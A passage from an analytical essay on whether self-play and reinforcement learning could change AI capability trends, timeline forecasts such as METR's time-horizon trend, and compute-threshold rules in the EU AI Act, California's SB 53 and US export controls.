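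*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Ord put pretraining for the o3 generation at around 10^25 FLOP. If McCandlish's figure includes RL, Anthropic reached the 2026 frontier with less than ten times that amount in total training compute. That would support Epoch AI's view that better methods can substitute for very large RL runs.

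Any such share also leaves out a lot of compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small part of research and development compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest includes experiments and failed runs, and developing a new RL method is likely to involve many of both.

### Returns when pretraining stood still

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published data that help separate the effects of pretraining from those of RL. Pachocki (2026) released the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, so if two models have the same loss but different abilities, the difference must come from something that happened after pretraining.

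GPT-4o and o3 are such a pair. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that their losses were about the same but that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability, and attributes much of the difference to RL. 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives more of Anthropic's figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
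| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These numbers allow a rough check on Ord's estimate that RL compute must grow a millionfold to match a GPT-sized jump. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. If GPT-4o had about as much as GPT-4, that tenfold increase added 10 points. A GPT-sized jump, which is a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, would then add 20 points. Going from o1 to o3 took at least ten times as much RL compute and added 6.5 points. At 6.5 points per tenfold increase, gaining 20 points would take about 1,000 times as much RL compute, compared with Ord's 1,000,000.

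The estimate is based on four models and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It probably overstates RL's benefit, because o3 may have used more inference compute than o1, and the index may give more weight to the maths and programming tasks that RL targets. Still, it agrees with what Epoch AI's reply would imply if the slope had doubled.

Capability trends show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own capability index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models and RL. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the speed of progress roughly doubled once at each of two companies, at OpenAI in 2024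 and at Anthropic in late 2025. This may be because Anthropic adopted large-scale RL later, although many people credit the second acceleration to AI coding assistants.

Ord's premise that pretraining scaling had stalled now looks out of date, though it was a fair description of OpenAI when he wrote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of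 text.

It is unclear how much compute the improvement took. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as proof that pretraining still works but would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute. If the gains came from larger pretraining runs, RL compute could also grow without its share of the total rising. If they came from better data or algorithms, pretraining now needs less compute for the same result, and RL has to achieve more per unit of compute to match it.

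### How an autocurriculum changes the price

A rollout provides a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass-or-fail result is

H = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

| Success rate | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.81 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 |

A task that the model solves half the time therefore gives about twelve times as much information per rollout as one it solves 1% of the time. On a fixed set of tasks, the information runs out as the model improves, because tasks move from the first row towards the last. A proposer can prevent this by continuing to write tasks that the model solves about half the time, and the reward rules in Absolute Zero and SPADE encourage it to do so.

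The proposer uses compute too. Suppose that writing and checking a task takes as much compute as two of the solver's rollouts, that one task in four is usable, and that the solver attempts each usable task eight times. Producing each usable task then takes as much compute as eight rollouts, which doubles the compute per attempt, so the system gets half a bit per rollout's worth of compute. That is six times what it would get from tasks with a 1% success rate, about the same as from tasks with a 10% success rate, and less than from human-written tasks that the model solves a quarter of the time.

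The proposer's share of compute depends on the number of attempts per task. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends spreading compute over more problems when a training run has few steps, and making more attempts at each problem when it has many. A proposer would therefore take a larger share of compute in short runs, where each task gets fewer attempts. A model that judges answers also uses compute, which *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes in the RL budget. Self-play studies that count only the solver's rollouts understate the compute the method uses.

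Developers can also get some of the benefit without a proposer. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time, and excluded from each update any problem on which all sixteen attempts had the same result. Both changes raised the model's performance ceiling in early tests. In longer tests of the full recipe, removing any one component mostly affected how quickly the model reached its ceiling. Self-play has to do better than this kind of filtering, which takes almost no extra compute until suitable problems run out.

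Even a perfect proposer can't provide more than one bit per rollout, and Ord's comparison with pretraining already assumes that maximum. It could provide more bits per token by writing shorter tasks. Replacing one million-token task with a hundred 10,000-token tasks would provide up to 100 bits for the same number of tokens. Bailey's Conjecturer does something similar when it writes easier versions of theorems that the Solver can't prove. This calculation doesn't show whether practice on short tasks teaches a model to manage long ones.

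A bit of information also doesn't guarantee that the model learns anything useful. If the task is to guess a coin toss, the success rate is 50% and every result provides a full bit, but the model can't improve. Wang and colleagues found that several self-play methods stopped producing new information after a few rounds. A proposer saves compute only while it keeps finding tasks the model can learn from.

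### Comparing self-play with pretraining

Ord shows how expensive a GPT-sized jump would be if a developer increased only RL. In practice a developer can divide a larger budget between RL and pretraining. Suppose their contributions simply add up:

score = a log P + b log R

If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds a points to the score and a tenfold increase in RL compute adds b points, the best share of a fixed total for RL is b/(a + b). Ord's estimate makes b a third of a, so even under his assumptions RL should get a quarter of the compute, which is a large part. The rough slopes from OpenAI's models, 10 points for pretraining and 6.5 for RL, put RL's share at 39%. Under Ord's estimate, a tenfold increase in both kinds of compute raises the score by a third more than a tenfold increase in pretraining alone.

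In this simple model, an autocurriculum that makes every rollout twelve times as informative has the same effect as multiplying R by twelve. The score rises once, by b log 12, and the best division of the budget stays the same. Self-play would have to raise b to justify a growing share of the budget, for example by keeping tasks informative as the model improves. Most self-play studies on language models report the gain at only one budget, so their results can't show whether self-play gives a one-time saving in compute or a steeper slope. An experiment to test this would have to compare self-play with RL on well-filtered human tasks at several budgets, and count the proposer's compute each time.

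The balance would also change if developers ran out of training text. Extra pretraining compute would then improve models less, and self-play could become the better use of compute even at an efficiency that looks poor today. But Ord expects models to gain fewer unplanned abilities as RL makes up more of their training. A self-play system that matched pretraining on maths and code could still be a poor replacement for it on other tasks.

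## What a shift would mean for timelines

A new training method can change a forecast by making models better once, after which progress continues at the old pace, or by making progress faster from then on. The leading forecasts have no separate variable for the training method, so a forecaster who expects self-play to matter has to estimate both effects and add them to the forecast manually.

### What the forecasts extrapolate

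The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled professionals first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses the time they need as the measure of each task's difficulty. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizons of the leading models lie close to a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, so a single doubling time describes their growth.

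*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours. This trend uses only release dates and test results, so it doesn't account for training method. Extrapolating it assumes that developers will keep finding improvements as fast as they have so far.

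The choice of tasks also affects the measured doubling time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the doubling time for models since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changes the doubling time by less than 10% but could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, an error of that size would move every forecast date by about four months.

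Other forecasts are based on effective compute. They estimate how much of it AI would need to automate a given share of AI research, then project when developers will have that much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is one example, and it lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of its two main uncertainties. A new training method would count as algorithmic progress, along with better network designs and cleaner data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models that progress as

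dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. If λ is 0.5, for example, quadrupling experiment compute doubles the rate of progress. The equation has no separate term for a breakthrough in training.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It forecasts milestones such as the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model originally used METR's trend to estimate the effective compute needed to reach that milestone. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to METR's trend, company revenue and coding uplift,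 which is the factor by which AI speeds up engineers.

In August, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. In this simple forecast, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Self-play could shorten the five-month doubling time, but so could anything else that makes AI more useful to engineers.

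The full model includes the effect of AI on the speed of AI research, but it still underestimated recent progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Much of this change rests on evidence that outsiders can't examine, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

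### A one-off gain compared with a faster pace

The time horizon must double log2(167/27), or 2.6, times to grow from 27 hours to a work-month of 167 hours. At the current pace, that would take 9.5 months. The table compares two possible effects of a new training method. One multiplies the horizon by four immediately, and the other shortens the doubling time to 3.0 months. Both are illustrations, since nobody has measured how self-play would affect a frontier model's horizon.

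| Time horizon | Current pace | One-off fourfold gain | Doubling every 3.0 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 9.5 months | 2.3 months | 7.9 months |
| Work-year (about 2,000 hours) | 22.4 months | 15.2 months | 18.6 months |
| 55 work-years | 43.2 months | 36.0 months | 36.0 months |

A one-off fourfold gain equals two doublings, so it saves 7.2 months whatever the target horizon. The faster pace saves only 1.6 months in reaching a horizon of one work-month, plus 0.6 months for each further doubling. It therefore takes three years to match the one-off gain, and by then the horizon is so long that the extrapolation means little. For someone planning for the next two years, a large one-off gain matters more than a modest change of pace.

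When forecasters revise their estimates of the pace of progress, their dates move a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one, which accounts for part of the change.

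### From compute-equivalent gain to time saved

Researchers are more likely to measure a new method's compute-equivalent gain, G, than its effect on time horizons. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, growth alone would take t years to provide the same improvement, where g^t = G. The time saved is therefore

t = log G / log g

Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a threefold gain saves 5.7 months, a tenfold gain saves a year and a hundredfold gain saves two years.

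Counting only the growth of training compute gives longer times. Multiplying Genewein and colleagues' estimates for hardware and spending gives a growth factor of 3.75 a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain saves 1.7 years. A developer would need that long to get the same improvement from more chips without better algorithms. In practice algorithms also improve, so g = 10 is better for estimating how much sooner a milestone would arrive.

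The formula assumes that g stays constant, that the new method adds to other improvements instead of replacing some of them, and that G is the same on a frontier model as in the experiment that measured it. The last assumption often fails. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network design that has the same effect as 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10^20 FLOP and 4 times the compute in a run of 10^25 FLOP. The formula gives a saving of two weeks for the small run and seven months for the large one. A gain that keeps growing with scale also makes progress faster, because each year's larger training runs benefit more from it.

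With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, roughly as fast as effective compute. If both figures are right, a fourfold gain in either one saves about seven months. The two rates may not stay this close, since horizons grew only about threefold a year before 2024, according to the post *METR Time Horizons*.

### Whether reasoning models bent the trend

These calculations add the gains from self-play to the existing trend, but self-play might only keep that trend going. Developers have changed their methods many times, and the trend data already include the resulting gains. At the rate of algorithmic progress estimated by Genewein and colleagues, a threefold gain from self-play could be one year of the progress already included in the trend.

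Reasoning models suggest that new methods can speed up progress rather than only sustain the existing trend. These models brought large-scale RL into language models, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizons began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024.

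Part of the change in time horizons may come from the way METR measures them. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's revised estimates, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Models crossed this easier range at around the time reasoning models arrived. But this can't explain the faster rise in Epoch AI's index, which doesn't use human completion times, or the rapid doubling since horizons passed 30 minutes.

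It is unclear whether the faster pace will last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizeable share of compute. Popst argues similarly in a forum comment that companies were scaling up expensive methods from a very low base, which can't continue for long. As of November 2026 there was little sign of a slowdown, but AI's help with research may have become the cause of the faster pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

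If RL and AI assistance had each doubled the pace, the frontier would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. It isn't, which is why nostalgebraist suspects RL reached Anthropic later. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that the less of the speedup one attributes to AI assistance, the more one should conclude that progress itself has become easier. nostalgebraist's explanation is therefore the more encouraging one for someone who expects self-play to speed up progress, because it attributes more of the speedup to a training method.

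RL probably raised the pace for as long as its compute grew much faster than all other compute. At Epoch AI's rates, reasoning models' lead over other models grows by 8 points a year. Over two years, it would grow by 16 points, a gain that would take 2.7 years on the slower trend. If the pace then fell back, the result would look like a large one-off gain spread over two years. Self-play could follow the same course, since it too would start from a small share of training compute. But METR's data go back only to 2019 and contain one clear change in pace, so they can't show how often new methods have such an effect.

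Forecasters who missed this bend underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress. The record is less clear for time horizons. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 and decided by March that this was much too low. November's figure was 27 hours, but METR had switched to harder tasks, so it is not directly comparable with the prediction.

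### Three scenarios for self-play

The sizes below are rough illustrations. They are based on the estimate from OpenAI's models that a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 6.5 points to a capability index, and on the assumption that time horizons keep pace with the index.

| Scenario | Effect | Time saved to a work-month | Time saved to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play plateaus | One-off gain of 0 to 5 index points | 0 to 4 months | 0 to 4 months |
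| Self-play complements pretraining | Doubling time falls from 3.6 to about 3.2 months | About 1 month | About 3 months |
| Self-play scales on its own | Doubling time halves to 1.8 months | About 5 months | About 11 months |

If self-play plateaus, it provides a one-time saving in RL compute. If better-chosen tasks make RL compute six times as effective, the gain is 5 index points, or about four months of progress at 14 points a year. Developers who already filter their tasks well would save much less compute.

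In the complement scenario, self-play keeps supplying useful tasks as pretrained models improve, so extra RL compute raises the index more. Suppose a tenfold increase in RL compute added 10 points instead of 6.5, matching the rough figure for pretraining. With compute growing 3.75-fold a year, the index would rise by 16 points a year instead of 14. The doubling time would still be longer than 3.0 months, because reaching 3.0 would require RL to add more points per tenfold increase than pretraining does.

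Self-play could also matter a great deal to timelines without visibly accelerating progress. If developers ran short of human text and tasks, and the doubling time returned to seven months, reaching a work-month would take 18 months instead of 9.5. Self-play that prevented this slowdown would save about nine months, but the trend line would look the same as it does now. This is the strongest form of the objection about past methods.

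No experiment supports a particular number for the third scenario, and halving the doubling time is only an example. A system of the kind that scenario describes would also have to catch up with pretrained models before it could affect the frontier. By Ord's estimate, RL compute has already grown by a factor large enough to close the compute gap between Cowsik and colleagues' models and Kimi K2, but more compute would not supply the facts about the world that self-generated data lacks. The results with language models so far fit the first two scenarios much better.

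### What could slow the effect

Self-play works best where a program can check the answer, and METR's main trend is based on tasks of that kind. Self-play could therefore shorten that trend's doubling time while doing little for work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two METR tests of such work. Models designed new AI evaluations in one test, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

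The difference between AI's performance on tests and in ordinary work is already large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's trend with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace, which is more time than any of the three scenarios saves. A forecast of when AI will do whole jobs therefore depends more on how well test results carry over to real work than on whether self-play succeeds. Richer simulators, which developers have yet to build, might narrow the difference.

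Self-play also takes compute away from the experiments that improve everything else. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, with λ at 0.5, a developer that moved half its experiment compute to self-play runs would slow its other algorithmic progress by 29%. Davidson thinks the recent speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of experiment compute will hold back progress, but says the shortage could still matter later.

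Even a developer with unlimited chips would be limited by how long each training attempt takes. AlphaZero's training games were very short, but an AI agent that works four times as fast as a person would need about 42 hours for one attempt at a task that takes a person a month of working hours. If training needed 1,000 updates, each based on attempts by the latest version of the model, it would take almost five years, however many attempts ran in parallel. Developers can shorten this by updating the model before all the attempts have finished, or by training it on smaller pieces of the task, though training on pieces helps only if the skills carry over to the whole task.

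## What a shift would mean for rules based on compute

Laws in Europe and the United States use training compute to identify the AI models that need the most scrutiny. This works if models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and if each model has a training run that a regulator can find and measure. Multi-agent training makes both conditions less likely to hold, although a large self-play system would still need many chips.

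### Why legislators chose training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the case for basing rules on compute. A developer can estimate a run's compute before the run begins, so legal duties can apply during training. A cloud provider can check the figure from chip usage without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also tracks cost, so rules based on it spare small companies. In 2024, renting the chips for 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million, and 10^26 cost about $70 million. Finally, gaming a compute threshold is much harder than lowering a benchmark score on purpose, because with any given method a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model.

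The weak point of rules based on compute is the link between compute and danger, which depends on three imperfect correlations. More compute usually means lower loss, lower loss usually means greater capability, and greater capability usually means greater risk. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute only as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and then to test those models to decide which safeguards they need. They accept that compute will become a worse guide if pretraining comes to matter less for a model's final abilities, but they expected any such change to be gradual.

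They also advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because scaling laws described pretraining, developers fine-tune models too often to keep remeasuring them, and fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The last reason no longer holds as well. Grok 4's RL may have used as much compute as its pretraining, and if so, this method would miss half the total. AlphaZero had no pretraining, so its count would be zero.

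### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

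California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. It covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold, and it has a separate category for those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

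The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP may already be too high to cover every leading model. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models each took less compute than that to train. If its count includes RL, some of the most capable models in the world fall below California's threshold. A single model above the threshold would still be enough to bring Anthropic under the law.

### What counts as training compute

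Compute used for RL counts toward the training total in both the EU and California. California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or "other material modifications", according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data or abandoned runs.

The Commission's much more detailed guidelines include, as a general rule, "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". If a model writes 100 private training samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines don't mention rollouts by name, but the same reasoning covers both successful and failed ones.

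| Compute spent on | Does it count towards the EU line? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Models whose parameters the developer merges into the final model | Yes |
| Synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores the answers | No |
| Training a "parent" model that the final model learns to imitate (distillation) | No |
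| Failed experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

These rules can determine whether a real model exceeds the threshold. Pretraining Kimi K2.5, including the earlier training of Kimi K2, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated at six operations per parameter per token. That is below the threshold of 10^25, but another 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP of RL would bring the model up to it. The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 8 × 10^24 for a model that was slightly over the threshold.

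The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission also says its list of exclusions may change as the technology changes.

### Counting a league

Suppose a developer trains twelve language-model agents in a league like AlphaStar's, where some agents exist mainly to expose the weaknesses of others. Each agent's own moves and parameter updates take 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold. The league as a whole takes 2.4 × 10^25, more than twice the threshold. The developer then releases one agent and deletes the rest.

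The released agent's own compute was 2 × 10^24, but it also learned from its opponents' moves. If generating moves takes half of each agent's compute, the opponents' moves in its games took about another 10^24, for a total of about 3 × 10^24. The guidelines fairly clearly count the compute used to generate these moves, because the moves are private synthetic data.

The other eleven agents' training is harder to classify. The released agent would be weaker if it had faced weaker opponents, so their training contributed to its capabilities, and under the general rule the count should be 2.4 × 10^25. However, the guidelines exempt the training of "auxiliary" models and give reward models as an example. Like a reward model, an opponent affects the learner's rewards without passing on any parameters. The guidelines mention neither opponents nor problem-setters, so the developer could defend a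 count of 3 × 10^24 and the Commission could defend one eight times as high.

Whether the final model exceeds the threshold also depends on how the developer makes it from the twelve agents. If the developer averages their parameters into one model, the guidelines explicitly count the training of all twelve, and the model exceeds the threshold. If it trains a new model to imitate the twelve (distillation), their training doesn't count, and the new model could easily fall below the threshold. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

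The total is lower if all twelve agents start from the same pretraining run. Suppose that run accounts for 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of each agent's compute. Adding up the agents' totals would count it twelve times. Counting it once gives 1.5 × 10^24 + 12 × 0.5 × 10^24 = 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the league, which is below the threshold. The guidelines treat everything a developer does after a large pretraining run as development of the same model. That would be a good reason to count the league as one model, but its total would still be below the threshold.

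Problem-setters raise a similar difficulty. Absolute Zero uses one model to write and solve problems, so all the compute counts. If the developer used two separate models, the compute used to generate problems, including rejected ones, would still count as synthetic data generation, but the compute used to train the problem-setter might not. A developer could therefore lower its official total without using less compute.

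A company that runs self-play on someone else's model can add even more compute before its duties change. It takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For Kimi K2, that limit would allow almost 10^24 FLOP of self-play.

Some self-play systems might avoid the laws altogether. California's definition covers only models trained on "a broad data set". A company that trained an agent entirely on the agent's own experience, as Ineffable Intelligence hopes to, could argue that it had used no such data set. The EU's guidelines exclude a model that can only play chess, however much compute was used to train it. But they let the Commission treat a model as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks, even if it doesn't fit the usual description.

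### Where the rollouts run

In pretraining, thousands of chips adjust the same parameters. They have to exchange their adjustments after every batch, often within seconds, so developers usually put them close together with very fast connections. A group of chips generating rollouts, by contrast, needs a copy of the current model and can then work for minutes or hours without contacting the others.

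A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes 80 seconds to send to another data centre over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The data centre sends back text and scores, which come to only a few megabytes for a million-token rollout. Each copy of the model still needs several closely connected chips, but the copies can be on different continents.

AlphaZero used almost 80 times as many chips to generate games as to train its networks, though the chips that generated games were an older generation. Language models need far more compute for each update, so their split between generating data and training would be less extreme.

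A large training run is harder to spot when its rollouts are spread across many sites. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 90 days needs about 32,000 chips if each sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. If rollouts take 80% of the compute, the developer could spread about 26,000 of those chips over thirteen sites with 2,000 each. The main site would have about 6,400, the number needed for an ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP over the same period. An inspector who looked only for very large clusters would underestimate the project's compute by a factor of five.

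Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects a shift to inference to weaken data centre monitoring, rules that require cloud companies to know their customers, and chip export controls, because more companies can supply inference than can host a giant pretraining run. This argument concerns models that customers are already using, but generating rollouts during training is also inference, and to a cloud company it would look much like a chatbot answering questions. A chatbot's parameters usually stay the same for weeks, while a site generating rollouts receives new ones many times a day, so a cloud company that logged these transfers might be able to tell the two apart.

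Spreading out the chips doesn't reduce how many the developer needs. The developer may need more, since chips usually run well below their top speed when they generate text. Someone still has to buy or rent the chips and pay for the electricity. Splitting the work among ten cloud companies would hide its size from each of them, but not from an authority that could combine their records. The thresholds rely mainly on developers reporting their own totals, which they can do wherever their chips are. Dispersed rollouts therefore matter much less for ordinary compliance than when a developer is trying to hide a run.

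### Export controls

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips, but Chinese companies could get around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

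Self-play could weaken such controls in two ways. A developer with few advanced chips could save them for updating the model and generate rollouts on older or domestically made chips, a split similar to the one used to train AlphaZero. The developer could also rent from many small foreign data centres, each of which might supply too little computing power to count as significant. How well the rule works in that case depends on whether officials add up a customer's use across all its suppliers.

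Both methods have limits. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, and every rented site needs a full copy of the model, which gives thieves more places to steal it from. Self-play also takes a lot of compute, so a country that is short of chips overall gains much less from it than one that is short only of large clusters.

### Ord's argument about inference

A threshold on training compute can also miss capability that a model gains from extra compute after training. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. The first model is below every threshold for high-risk models, even though it performs like one that is above them all. Very few users could afford so much inference on every task, so this matters most for people who need only a few answers, such as someone trying to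 build a biological weapon.

Ord doesn't conclude that governments should abandon the thresholds. Extra inference often stops helping after a point, and models trained with more compute benefit from it too, so the systems with the largest training runs will probably still be the most capable.

Self-play has almost the opposite effect on the compute count because it uses inference during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned through the same loop of search and training as AlphaZero. After 29 million games, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search, about professional level, and 5,185 with search. The compute for all those games went into training, so the EU's rules would count it if the system were a general-purpose model. A language model that improved in this way would move towards the threshold as it became more capable, which is how the threshold is meant to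 work.

Ord worries more about secrecy. The EU's duties apply to models that a developer puts on the market, so a company could keep improving a model internally without outsiders knowing how capable it had become. The Commission's guidelines reduce this problem for models intended for the market by saying that developers should estimate total training compute before pretraining begins and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. But a company that used a model only for its own research might never have to report it. Open-ended training also makes an early estimate difficult because it has no planned end, so the developer would have to keep a running total.

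### Rules for developers, capabilities and inference

One alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. Ord suggests that growing secrecy may strengthen the case for this. Regulating companies would solve the league problem, because all twelve agents belong to the same developer, so it wouldn't matter which agent the compute was counted toward.

The difficulty is choosing which companies to cover. California's $500 million threshold is based on revenue, so it doesn't count the $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised from investors. A threshold based on research spending or total compute would cover such a company. It would also cover large companies that spend heavily on harmless systems, such as weather models, unless the law limited it to general-purpose AI. New York legislators are considering a step in this direction, a second version of the RAISE Act that would require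 independent audits and could limit the computing resources AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

Regulators could instead act on what a model can do. A test of hacking ability gives the same result whether the model learned from people or from an opponent, so it avoids the counting problem. The EU already allows this, since the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Ord notes that California's law doesn't allow this.

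Heim and Koessler object that capability tests are expensive and come too late to serve as a first filter. A company can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, and by the time it can, someone may already have stolen the model. Testing every small model would also be a large burden. They propose using compute to decide which models to test. This works for self-play only if the count includes enough of the system's compute to trigger a test.

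A third option is a threshold that takes inference into account. Ord suggests covering models pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, along with models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their later training lets them make use of a lot of inference. A self-play language model would often fall into the second group. Ord admits that this would complicate the rules and make the threshold less clear. Limiting inference itself would be harder still, because customers decide how much to use after the model's release. Giving the model a generous inference budget during safety tests is more practical, and the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models already calls for developers to account for inference.

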